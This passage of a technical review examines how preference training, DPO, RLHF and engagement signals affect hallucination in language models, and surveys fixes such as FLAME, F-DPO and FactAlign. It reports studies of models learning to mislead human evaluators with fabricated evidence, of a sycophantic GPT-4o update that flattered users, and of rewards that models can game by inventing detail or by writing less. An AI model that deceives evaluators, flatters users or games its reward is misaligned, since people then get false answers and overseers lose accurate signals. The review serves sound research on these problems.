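PaLM 2-S learned the unknown facts slowly, and the damage appeared only as it learned them. Stopping after five to ten passes over the data avoided most of it. The damage was worst when the training set contained only unknown facts. With that set, the model still got 95.6% of the test questions it had reliably answered correctly before fine-tuning right if training stopped early. After fifty passes, it got only 55.8% of them right.

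Memorising unknown facts is therefore unlikely to explain the larger Llama-2's decline. Based on the batch sizes Lin and colleagues report, their fine-tuning made about three passes over the data and their DPO made fewer than two, although models may differ in how quickly they memorise.

Imitation could work faster than memorisation. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites Kang and colleagues' (2024) finding that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the unfamiliar examples in its training data. A model trained on detailed biographies of people it knew nothing about may therefore write equally detailed biographies of other people it doesn't know.

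### Newer DPO runs

More recent evidence covers more models but measures less about each. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) ran standard DPO on seven open models as a baseline for their own method. GPT-4o-mini gave each answer as a whole a factuality grade from 0 to 10, and answers below 5 counted as hallucinations.

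After standard DPO, the hallucination rate rose in five of the seven models and fell in two. It rose from 18.2% to 23.8% for Qwen2-7B and fell from 42.4% to 30.2% for the newer Qwen3-8B. Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that standard DPO often makes models less factual because it rewards fluency and confidence. But the average across the seven models rose only from 22.0% to 22.1%. If DPO were equally likely to help or harm each model, there would be about a 23% chance of five or more getting worse.

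This design can't separate the effect of incentives from the effect of gaps in a model's knowledge either. All seven models learned from the same preference pairs, which could easily contain facts that a particular model didn't know. The main results also don't include claim counts or comparisons between answers of similar length, so a model could have received a worse grade just by writing more.

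### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and developers train them largely on mathematics and code. Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of prompts that call for long answers. GPT-4o judged which model in each pair gave the better answers.

| Model | Mean precision | Detail level | Win rate against its counterpart |
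|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |

Both reasoning models had lower precision on all six sets. QwQ-32B gave more true claims, so its lower precision could partly reflect fuller answers. DeepSeek-R1 gave fewer true claims on every set, so extra useful detail can't explain its lower precision.

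GPT-4o nevertheless preferred the answers of both reasoning models. The clearest case is Factory-Hard, a set of difficult prompts on which QwQ-32B had a precision of 13.9% and its counterpart 22.6%. The two gave almost the same number of true claims (8.8 and 8.9), but QwQ-32B won 75.7% of the comparisons. A developer who used these judgements as preference labels would mostly train towards the less accurate model's answers.

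These results are better evidence about the judge than about the effects of preference training. The models in each pair differ by several stages of training, and DeepSeek built R1 from the base version of V3, not from the chat model in the table. Chen and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on logical tasks neglects factuality, but they do not test this explanation.

DeepSeek's R1 is less accurate than V3 in long answers but more accurate on short questions. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that R1 answered 28.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 23.8% for V3. On TriviaQA, R1 scored 79.0% and V3 scored 76.8%. A loss of factual knowledge alone is therefore unlikely to explain why R1's long answers are less accurate.

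However, accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model guesses, and a model that guesses more could give both more right answers and more false ones. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that several reasoning models, including R1, hallucinated much more than their counterparts on three other benchmarks. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) still treats the question as open for models that have gone through a full sequence of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

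Yao and colleagues also found large drops in factual accuracy in models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks without fine-tuning them first. One of these, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, scored 15.5% on TriviaQA, compared with 45.4% for its base model. They traced many of these errors to repetitive reasoning and to final answers that contradicted the reasoning. Raters' preference for long answers can't have caused this drop, because the rewards came from automatic checks on tasks such as mathematics. A drop in factual accuracy after reinforcement learning is therefore not enough to show that human preferences caused it.

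### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training changes how well people detect errors. This is the study of fabricated evidence that Lamparth and colleagues summarise. Wen and colleagues asked Llama-2 7B to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, in one run using a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

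The researchers hired 35 people to judge responses from before and after training. The evaluators had the story in front of them and three minutes for each response. After training on the Arena reward, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. On questions that both versions got wrong, evaluators accepted 46.7% of the original model's answers and 70.2% of the trained model's.

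In other words, the share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from about 53% to 30%. In the earlier illustration, where a rater gives one point per claim and takes off five for each falsehood noticed, this drop would make a claim worth adding if it had more than a 33% chance of being true, down from 62%. Real raters may notice a single false claim more or less often than they notice a wrong answer.

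The model fabricated evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while afterwards evaluators found it more convincing. In one example, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with fabricated statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Wen and colleagues did not count the fabrications, so their result shows that training made fabrications more persuasive but doesn't show whether they became more frequent.

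As a control to separate the effect of incentive from that of knowledge, they also repeated the training with a reward for choosing the correct answer and none for a convincing argument. The model chose the correct answer more often, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than under the reward based on human judgements. Rewarding correctness did not improve the model's arguments, which were generally unconvincing and led evaluators to answer that they were unsure.

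However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the experiment's code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts). The code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward model did not see the stories. The model being trained could therefore earn reward for sounding right, with little chance of earning it through accuracy.

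When the researchers reran the Arena version with full stories, a newer Llama model and written-out reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories short again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, so they have not shown that people would still catch the remaining errors.

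In the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team replied that many developers have to truncate long texts, and that withholding the story from the reward model simulates people who have no time to check a long source. This fairly describes some rating work, but the original paper mentioned neither restriction and presented its setup as standard practice.

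According to the critique, the result applies only when the model lacks the information it needs and the reward can't detect the error. A request for a biography of an obscure person often meets both conditions. When the model can answer from material it has been given, the corrected run suggests that the same kind of human feedback can make it more accurate.

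## Checking ratings, votes and other engagement signals

Developers can use engagement signals both to train models and to choose between versions, although users seldom check the answers they respond to.

### How user responses reach the model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes using feedback from ChatGPT users both in training and in testing before a release. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can be one of these signals. Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and looking at their ratings, their choices between two answers and their usage patterns.

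Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* that OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' choices between two answers. ChatGPT showed users these comparisons millions of times a day, and staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily on these signals did well with users but improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning.

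All of these signals contain some information about truth. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI notes, but it doesn't show whether the reader spotted a false claim or disliked the tone. A choice between two answers can expose a contradiction. If Marta Helvig dies in Paris in one biography and in Tromsø in the other, the reader knows that at least one is wrong, but not which. Ratings should be more informative when users can check the answer themselves, for example by running code or comparing a summary with a report they have read.

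Users have time to discover an error before they decide whether to return, but the effect on the average return rate may be tiny. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of users normally return within a week, that only 50% return if they notice a false claim, and that 5% of users notice one. The false claims then lower the return rate from 60% to 59.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual significance level, a developer would need about 150,000 users on each version being compared. A friendlier tone that raised the return rate by one percentage point would more than offset the drop.

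### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, attributes this behavior to too much attention to short-term feedback.

In its fuller account from May, OpenAI describes several changes made together, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't report a training run that left out only the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

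User responses also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the A/B test looked good and OpenAI went ahead. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the New York Times reported that the winning version, known internally as "HH", was the favourite because its users came back more often.

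Return visits therefore didn't correct the bias in the ratings, at least over the length of that test. They might work better against invented facts, because a user can find out that a medal never existed but may never see flattery as an error.

The fault here was flattery rather than fabrication, since a flattering model may endorse a false belief that the user supplied. OpenAI published no count of false claims for the update, so it is unclear whether the update fabricated more than the previous version. At the time, OpenAI used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress rather than to block releases. It promised to start treating hallucination as a reason to block a release even when A/B results look good.

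In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users did what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign of usefulness. Alongside this policy, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

Return visits are still an engagement signal, and they matter commercially. According to Times reports cited by The Decoder, daily and weekly return rates became key measures of ChatGPT's success, and OpenAI later aimed to raise daily users by 5% before the end of 2025. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* cites record numbers of daily and weekly users as evidence of growth. OpenAI has also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when it uses feedback.

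### Training on a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on an audience's choices and then checked their output for invented content. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source.

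Each model wrote two messages from each source. GPT-4o-mini then chose between them in the role of each of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The characters saw the messages but not the source, so they had little chance of noticing a plausible invention. In the earlier illustration, this would put the detection rate d close to zero.

El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning discards the losing message and trains the model to reproduce the winner, together with the reasoning the model wrote before it. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each character wrote about the two messages. For a source a, messages $m_1$ and $m_2$, a winner $m_y$ and written comments $t_1$ to $t_{20}$, it minimises

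$$-\log \pi(m_y\mid a)\;-\;\sum_{i=1}^{20}\log \pi(t_i\mid a,m_1,m_2).$$

The first term alone is rejection fine-tuning. The second term gives the model some information about why a message won, which the choice itself does not provide.

The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains in sales, votes and engagement are percentage points above an even split, so the model with the 7.5% gain won 57.5% of comparisons against its untrained version.

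Only the social media figures come from a single model and training method. In sales, the gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, while the deception figure comes from Llama with text feedback. In elections, the gain comes from Llama and the disinformation figure from Qwen. Pairing figures from the same model and method changes the conclusion little, since Llama's 4.9-point gain in elections came with a 26.2% rise in disinformation.

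The base rates matter more. El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 sources per task. The percentages below are the share of messages their grader flagged.

| Reported rise | Model and method | Before training | After training | Same untrained model, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.0%, deceptive sales pitches | Llama, text feedback | 2.28% | 2.60% | 2.44% |
| 22.3%, disinformation in speeches | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.70% | 6.97% | about 6.6% |
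| 188.6%, disinformation in posts | Qwen, text feedback | 1.66% | 4.79% | 2.70% |

The rise in deceptive marketing is about three extra pitches in 1,024, and the rise in social media disinformation is about 32 extra posts. The last column is from a repeat of the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The instructions to the models don't mention the audience, so an untrained model should score about the same in both experiments, and the gap between its two scores roughly indicates how much the rate varies by chance. By that standard, the first two rises could easily be noise, but the third is too large to dismiss.

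The paper's standard deviations don't settle this, because they come from running the grader three times, not from retraining the model or having it write new messages.

In Llama's social media posts, by contrast, disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with text feedback, although the trained model won slightly more often than before. Part of this fall may be noise, because untrained Llama scored 5.86% in the second experiment. Text feedback raised the average rate across the two models only from 4.7% to 5.2%.

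Qwen's result partly held up with the second audience. Text feedback again raised its disinformation rate to 4.79%, this time from 2.70%, but rejection fine-tuning lowered it slightly, to 2.38%. The evidence that training for approval leads to invention is therefore strongest for one model, Qwen, when it is trained on the audience's comments as well as its choices. El and Zou conclude that the effect on disinformation depends on how the audience is specified.

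"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o, the grader, checked only whether a message contained a number, statistic or other quantity that was not explicitly in the source, so invented quotations didn't count. A correct calculation could count, such as a tournament's age when the article gave only the year it began. People checked 20 of the grader's verdicts on social media posts and agreed with 18, but 20 verdicts are too few to show how often the grader missed an invented number.

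One of the paper's examples suggests how a preference for detail could be involved. An article about a bombing in Quetta reported at least 78 deaths. The untrained model (Qwen or Llama, unspecified) gave no figure, the version trained with rejection fine-tuning correctly gave 78, and the version trained with text feedback gave 80. If training makes posts more specific, invented numbers could become more common even if each number is as reliable as before. Checking this would require the share of all numbers that were invented, but El and Zou report the share of posts with at least one invented number.

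They also have no control model trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the change could come from fine-tuning itself. The different results with the two audiences suggest that the choices matter, but could also reflect variation between training runs.

A commenter on *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, complained about the "spurious precision" of figures such as 188.6%. The complaint is fair, because the percentages are based on so few flagged messages.

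El and Zou also tested whether success with the simulated audience carried over to people. Participants chose which product description would make them more likely to buy. Across 49 products, they preferred the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). They did not judge accuracy, so the test supports the gain in persuasion but not the rise in deception.

The experiment also did not test long factual answers. The models wrote single persuasive paragraphs with the facts in front of them. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to penalise an invention, and they leave training on real human feedback to future work. Optimising for approval can lead a model to add invented numbers even when it has the source and instructions to follow it, but the size of any such effect in a chatbot's long answers is unknown.

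### Comparing winning and losing versions

OpenAI's accounts of training on real users' responses don't include counts of false claims. El and Zou checked for invented claims in their experiment, but they used a simulated audience. A developer who already runs A/B tests can get data on both real users' responses and false claims by taking the winning and losing versions from a finished test and counting the false claims each makes per answer.

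Both versions should answer the same factual prompts, drawn from the kind of traffic the test covered. If the number of false claims per answer has a standard deviation of 2.5 (a made-up but plausible figure), about 1,100 prompts would give the developer an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 false claims per answer. Checking all 2,200 answers would cost about $150 at BAFE's price. The developer may need fewer prompts, since both versions answer the same ones.

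If the winner makes more false claims at its usual length but not when the answers are the same length, users may simply like longer answers, as paid raters often do.

One test can't show that the engagement measure favours fabrication, because the two versions usually differ in many ways. A record of past tests is more useful. If the version that won on engagement made more false claims in 15 out of 20 tests, the measure probably selects for something that accompanies fabrication, since a fair coin would give 15 or more heads in 20 tosses only about 2% of the time. The developer should include tests whose winner was never released, because a later check may have screened out the worst winners.

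Users' choices between two answers can help explain the pattern if the developer fact-checks pairs of matched length, as with any other preference data. It helps to separate questions that users can check, such as those about a document they uploaded, from those they probably can't, such as those about an obscure person. If users reject the less accurate answer only when they can check it, the problem is that they don't detect the errors in the other cases, and the developer should not use their votes as a reward on questions they can't check without a separate fact check.

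To test the effect of training on user responses, the developer can train the same model with and without the user signal in the reward. A third copy, trained with the users' ratings randomly shuffled among the answers, would show how much of any change comes from adding a noisy reward.

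## Building preference pairs that favour true claims

Developers can use a fact check to decide which answer in a preference pair counts as the better one. Tian and colleagues' *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) introduced an early version of this method, and later versions follow much the same steps:

1. Choose prompts that call for facts.
2. Have the model write several answers to each prompt.
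3. Check the claims in each answer and calculate its factual precision.
4. Pair a more precise answer with a less precise one.
5. Train the model on the pairs with DPO.

This training is offline, meaning the developer collects and labels the answers before it starts, so a slow claim checker is acceptable. But the answers stay fixed as the model changes during training, so they become less and less like what the model would write.

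Tian and colleagues sampled ten short biographies of each of 355 well-known people and used every pair with unequal scores. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set could supply up to 13,320 pairs.

Suitable prompts are harder to find for a general chatbot. Lin and colleagues used their model to identify instructions that needed knowledge from Wikipedia, and it selected 1,013 of 3,200. When they skipped this filter and made factual pairs from every instruction, the precision of biographies rose slightly, from 45.0% to 46.8%, but the win rate against standard training fell from 51.7% to 46.8%. Chen and colleagues found a similar filter too unreliable on real conversations, so they instead used Llama 4 to write 7,000 new prompts modelled on real users' questions and on LongFact.

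### Choosing one pair from four answers

Suppose a model writes four biographies of Marta Helvig from memory, and a checker returns these made-up results:

| Answer | Words | True claims | False claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 200 | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| C | 210 | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| D | 300 | 20 | 20 | 50% |

Pairing the answer with the highest precision against the one with the lowest would select A over D, but A is one-fifth as long as D.

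Chen and colleagues choose the pair with the largest gap in precision that meets two conditions. The gap must be more than 10 percentage points, and the lengths $l_c$ and $l_r$ of the chosen and rejected answers must satisfy

$$\left|1-\frac{l_c}{l_r}\right| \le 0.1.$$

Only B and C are close enough in length, since 1 − 200/210 is about 0.05. Their gap is 20 points, so B becomes the chosen answer and C the rejected one. B has six more true claims and six fewer false ones in nearly the same number of words.

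A combined score can give a very different result. With K = 30, the F1@K scores are 0.42 for A, 0.80 for B, 0.60 for C and 0.57 for D. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest would make B preferred over A because B has sixteen more true claims, even though it also has six false claims and A has none.

Answers with matching word counts can still differ in detail. If a fifth answer had 205 words, with ten claims, all true, and a lot of general praise, it would be chosen over C because its precision is 100%. Requiring the chosen answer to have at least as many true claims as the rejected one would prevent this.

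### Why unmatched pairs lead to short answers

The most precise of several answers is often one of the shortest, because it leaves out doubtful claims. DPO reinforces any feature that regularly separates chosen answers from rejected ones. Stopping early is easy to learn because it is the same for every prompt, while the claims that are true vary by subject.

Chen and colleagues give this as their reason for matching lengths. Their main results don't include DPO on unmatched pairs, but their supervised fine-tuning stage hints at the effect. When they trained the model on the most precise of ten answers to each prompt, whatever its length, the number of true claims per answer fell by a quarter.

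Training on pairs that are not matched for length can make answers shorter or longer. When Lin and colleagues trained only on factual pairs, without matching lengths, biographies became about 5% shorter, but answers to the two sets of mixed factual prompts became more than 20% longer. This may be because they discarded any pair whose helpfulness scores differed by more than 0.5 on a five-point scale, which would have removed many pairs in which a bare but accurate answer was preferred to a full one.

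Matching works best with many samples per prompt. Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt, which gave them 45 possible pairs for each, and they got about 3,700 usable pairs from roughly 4,000 prompts. Four answers make only six pairs, so a developer who samples four would probably have to drop many more prompts.

There is less evidence about how large the gap in precision should be. In a 20-claim answer, a 10-point gap is only two claims, and a checker that often rejects true claims could produce that gap by mistake. Lin and colleagues compared two rules, one that paired the highest and lowest of four answers and one that used every pair with a gap of at least 20 points. Biography precision was 44.9% with the first and 45.0% with the second. Their checker's ranking of answers by number of errors correlated with the human ranking at only 0.34, so a better checker might matter more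 than a different gap.

### The model's own answers or outside text

Training a model to prefer answers from a more accurate source can backfire by teaching it to state details it doesn't know, as happened in Lin and colleagues' pilot study. Most of these methods therefore use the model's own answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* uses riskier DPO data, which contains eight answers to each question from models of three sizes. It chooses pairs based on both precision and coverage of a checklist, so the preferred answer may often come from the largest model and contain facts that a smaller model doesn't know.

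A developer could also edit one answer so that the two answers in a pair differ only in the truth of a claim. *EAVer* (2026) uses a similar method to train automated fact-checkers, keeping the whole record of a check and changing only the wrong verdicts. Of its 794 pairs, 405 correct a false "supported" and 389 correct a false "unsupported", so a fact-checker can't match every preferred verdict by rejecting every claim.

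Preference pairs are harder to build for a biography. Deleting the made-up medal from Helvig's biography shortens the preferred answer, while replacing it with a real award may introduce a fact the model doesn't know. Inserting a false claim into the rejected answer avoids both problems, but that error may be unlike the ones the model makes on its own.

### Better precision, lower win rate

Even carefully matched pairs can make answers worse in other ways. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering, first by supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO on their matched pairs. The results are averages over six sets of prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

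| Model | Precision | Detail level | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| After fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| After fine-tuning and DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |

DPO restored the lost detail and raised precision further, so a lack of detail can't explain the low win rate. A judge's preference for confident fabrication isn't enough to explain it either, because the same team's online training later reached similar precision with a win rate above 50%.

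Loss of relevance is a more likely explanation, because the pairs rewarded true claims whether or not they answered the question. The win rate stayed near 50% on biographies (48.3%) and LongFact (47.2%), where almost any fact about the subject is relevant, but was between 30% and 35% on the other four sets. Chen and colleagues don't report a direct test of relevance for this model.

Lin and colleagues saw a related trade-off with Llama-2 70B. When they trained it with DPO on factual pairs alone, GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of a model trained on ordinary pairs in only 40.8% of comparisons. But before any DPO it had won only 27.1%, so the factual pairs had still made its answers more useful. Chen and colleagues started from a model that had already been through ordinary preference training, so it had more usefulness to lose.

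### FLAME's mixture

FLAME, Lin and colleagues' remedy, changes both stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, it replaces the human-written answers to factual prompts with the pretrained model's own answers, and keeps the human answers to all other prompts. For DPO, it adds 4,211 pairs chosen for factual precision to the 18,603 ordinary pairs chosen for helpfulness.

The table separates the two changes. Win rates are on everyday instructions against the standard model in the first row.

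| Answers to factual prompts in fine-tuning | DPO pairs | Biography precision | Claims per biography | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Ordinary | 42.3% | 24.6 true, 35.0 false | 50.0% |
| Human | Factual | 47.1% | 19.8 true, 23.9 false | 40.8% |
| Human | Both | 44.9% | 23.7 true, 30.3 false | 51.7% |
| The model's own | Ordinary | 46.3% | 24.0 true, 28.7 false | 50.4% |
| The model's own (FLAME) | Both | 47.9% | 25.9 true, 28.5 false | 51.2% |

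FLAME raised precision from 42.3% to 47.9% and had a win rate of 51.2%. It made 6.5 fewer false claims per biography than standard training and slightly more true ones, so the gain in precision didn't come from leaving out correct information.

Most of the gain in precision on biographies came from the fine-tuning data. Changing the answers in that data raised precision by 4.0 points, and adding the factual pairs raised it by another 1.6. The pairs mattered more on the mixed factual prompts. On Alpaca Fact, for example, the new fine-tuning data raised precision from 41.6% to 43.9%, and adding the factual pairs raised it further to 48.7%.

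FLAME reduced the loss of precision in biographies but did not prevent it. DPO on the mixed pairs lowered precision from 49.5% to 47.9%, adding 6.0 true claims and 9.0 false ones per biography. On Alpaca Fact and FAVA, the same training added true claims and reduced the number of false ones.

Amatya and colleagues retrained the models at the same size. They used open reward models because Lin and colleagues had not released theirs, and a newer judge because OpenAI had retired the original. Biography precision was 54.2%, higher than the original result, but the win rate was only 37.7%. The substitutions may explain some of the difference, so whether FLAME preserves helpfulness probably depends on the reward model that selects the ordinary pairs.

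### Correcting existing labels

A developer who already has a large set of preference pairs may want to correct it instead of collecting new answers. Chaduvula and colleagues designed F-DPO (January 2026) for this. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer 0 if it is fully factual and 1 otherwise, and F-DPO swaps the preferred and rejected answers if only the preferred one is labelled 1.

It also changes the DPO loss. In the notation used earlier, let

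$$m=\log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_c|x)}-\log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_r|x)}.$$

Standard DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, while F-DPO minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big),$$

where Δh is 1 if only the chosen answer is factual and 0 if both answers have the same label. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend λ = 100.

The extra term keeps the training pressure high for longer. With β = 0.1, the value Lin and colleagues used, standard DPO's pressure on a pair is down to 0.7% of its maximum when m reaches 50, compared with 99.3% when the extra term is included with λ = 100.

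Chaduvula and colleagues built 45,000 pairs from a public preference set and from synthetic answers with deliberate errors. In 20,000 of them, only the chosen answer was factual. Standard DPO left the average hallucination rate across seven models almost unchanged, but F-DPO lowered it from 22.0% to 11.6%. The rate fell most for Qwen3-8B, from 42.4% to 8.4%, and rose for Gemma-2-2B, from 9.8% to 11.6%.

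They tested the two changes separately on five of the models:

| Training | Average hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 20.0% |
| With swapped labels | 16.3% |
| With the extra term | 13.1% |
| With both | 7.9% |

These results come from test prompts drawn from the same source as the training pairs. On AlpacaEval's everyday instructions, the average rate fell from 3.5% before training to 3.1% after F-DPO. The low starting rate left little room for improvement, but the result gives little reason to expect the large gains to carry over to other prompts.

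GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the models may have learned its preferences as well as the facts. In one published example, it gave a factuality score of 9 out of 10 to an answer that refused to help break an agency's encryption, and 1 to an answer that complied. Its reason for the low score was mainly that the answer promoted illegal acts. However, Chaduvula and colleagues found that its scores agreed strongly with human ratings on a sample of answers (a correlation of 0.8).

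The all-or-nothing label may also reintroduce a preference for short answers. In the earlier example, one answer has 10 claims and the other has 50, and each claim is 98% likely to be true. When exactly one of the two answers has no errors, it is the shorter one about 89% of the time. Under the labelling prompt, missing critical facts are also a fault, which may partly offset this preference, but the main results don't include answer lengths.

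### Labelling sentences

Whole-answer labels also reinforce any false claims in the chosen answer, such as the six in biography B. Sentence-level labels can avoid this.

Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, use KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each answer rather than a pair. For an answer y to a prompt x, let $r=\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{ref}(y|x)\big)$, and let $z_0$ be the model's average drift from the reference model. Leaving out some optional weights, the loss for each answer is 1 − v, where

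$$v=\begin{cases}\sigma(\beta(r-z_0)) & \text{for a good answer,}\\ \sigma(\beta(z_0-r)) & \text{for a bad one.}\end{cases}$$

FactAlign applies the same formula to each sentence, given the text before it, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{answer}+2\,\mathcal{L}_{sentence}.$$

A sentence counts as good only if Wikipedia passages support all its claims. An answer counts as good if its F1@100 is above 0.75. That threshold strongly favours long answers. An answer with 40 true claims and no false ones scores 0.57 and fails, while one with 80 true and 30 false claims scores 0.76 and passes.

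Huang and Chen trained the model for three rounds, sampling new answers from the updated model before each round, and mixed in ordinary preference data. They tested it on LongFact with an instruction to give as much detail as possible. The numbers of false claims given here are rough estimates based on the average precision and the average number of claims.

| Model | Precision | Claims per answer | False claims per answer | F1@100 |
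|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 77.4% → 79.6% | 67 → 135 | 15 → 28 | 61.7 → 86.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 74.4% → 78.3% | 82 → 107 | 21 → 23 | 66.9 → 82.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | 71.9% → 78.5% | 122 → 133 | 34 → 29 | 80.0 → 87.3 |

Gemma's large gain in F1@100 came mostly from making twice as many claims, and its number of false claims nearly doubled too. Llama, which already wrote long answers, improved on every measure.

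The best evidence for sentence labels comes from single-round tests on Gemma. Precision was 77.4% before training. It fell to 73.3% when Huang and Chen trained the model with only whole-answer labels and ordinary preference data, but was 78.4% when they also used sentence labels.

Training on the ordinary preference data alone lowered precision to 69.9% but raised F1@100 from 61.7 to 68.9. The model made more true claims, but the number of false claims grew by a larger proportion. This is further evidence that standard preference training can add false claims, although the preferred answers came from other models and may have contained facts unfamiliar to the model being trained.

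Leaving out the ordinary data was even worse, as precision fell to 65.7% and the model often repeated itself. Similarly, when Amatya and colleagues retrained Gemma for three rounds without that data, F1@100 fell by 2.6 points instead of rising by 24.8. In their tests, the trained model that Huang and Chen released scored 2.7 points higher than the model it started from.

DPO can also use finer labels. *Mask-DPO* (2025) masks part of the training signal so that hallucinated content counts for less. To avoid rewarding the quirks of one checker, it evaluates with FActScore as well as the checker that labelled its training data. Chen and colleagues also used different models to check claims during online training and in the final tests.

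### On the same model

Amatya and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with FLAME and FactAlign and scored both with VeriScore. Neither significantly improved precision.

| Model | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Biography precision | Alpaca Fact precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.0 | 15.6 | 35.1% | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 12.9 | 33.8% | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 15.4 | 34.3% | 59.8% |

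FLAME's biographies contained fewer false claims but also fewer true ones, so a developer who looked only at the false claims would have mistaken giving less information for being more accurate.

Amatya and colleagues ran each training method only once, with a smaller budget than the original work, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They started from a model that Meta had already tuned thoroughly, whereas Lin and colleagues started from a pretrained one. Chen and colleagues' matched pairs produced a much larger gain on the same Llama model, but Amatya and colleagues left that offline method out of their comparison.

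## Designing rewards for reinforcement learning on long answers

A flawed score can do more damage in online reinforcement learning than in training on fixed pairs, because the model can arrive at high-scoring kinds of answer that the reward's designers did not anticipate.

Rewards for long answers tend to fail either by giving credit for detail without checking it, so that the model scores higher by making up details, or by only penalizing false claims, so that it can score higher by writing less.

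Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, saw signs of the first failure when they trained two Qwen3 models with another model's 0-to-10 rating of overall quality as the reward. The share of false claims rose for both models on both sets of factual prompts, by 0.7 to 4.2 percentage points. The rating barely depended on accuracy. When they corrected the factual error in one sample answer, its score rose by only 0.1.

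### Precision, detail and relevance in one reward

Chen and colleagues, the Meta team behind the length-matched pairs in the last section, designed a reward with three parts. For an answer with F supported claims out of T, it is

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\ln(1+F)+\mu W,$$

where W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's answer and 0 otherwise. The first part is factual precision, with 1 added to T so that an answer without claims doesn't cause a division by zero. The second part rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each further supported claim worth less than the one before. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

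The weight λ determines how many false claims the model can make without lowering its reward. Suppose one answer has 9 true claims out of 10, another has 60 out of 90, and the judge gives both the same verdict.

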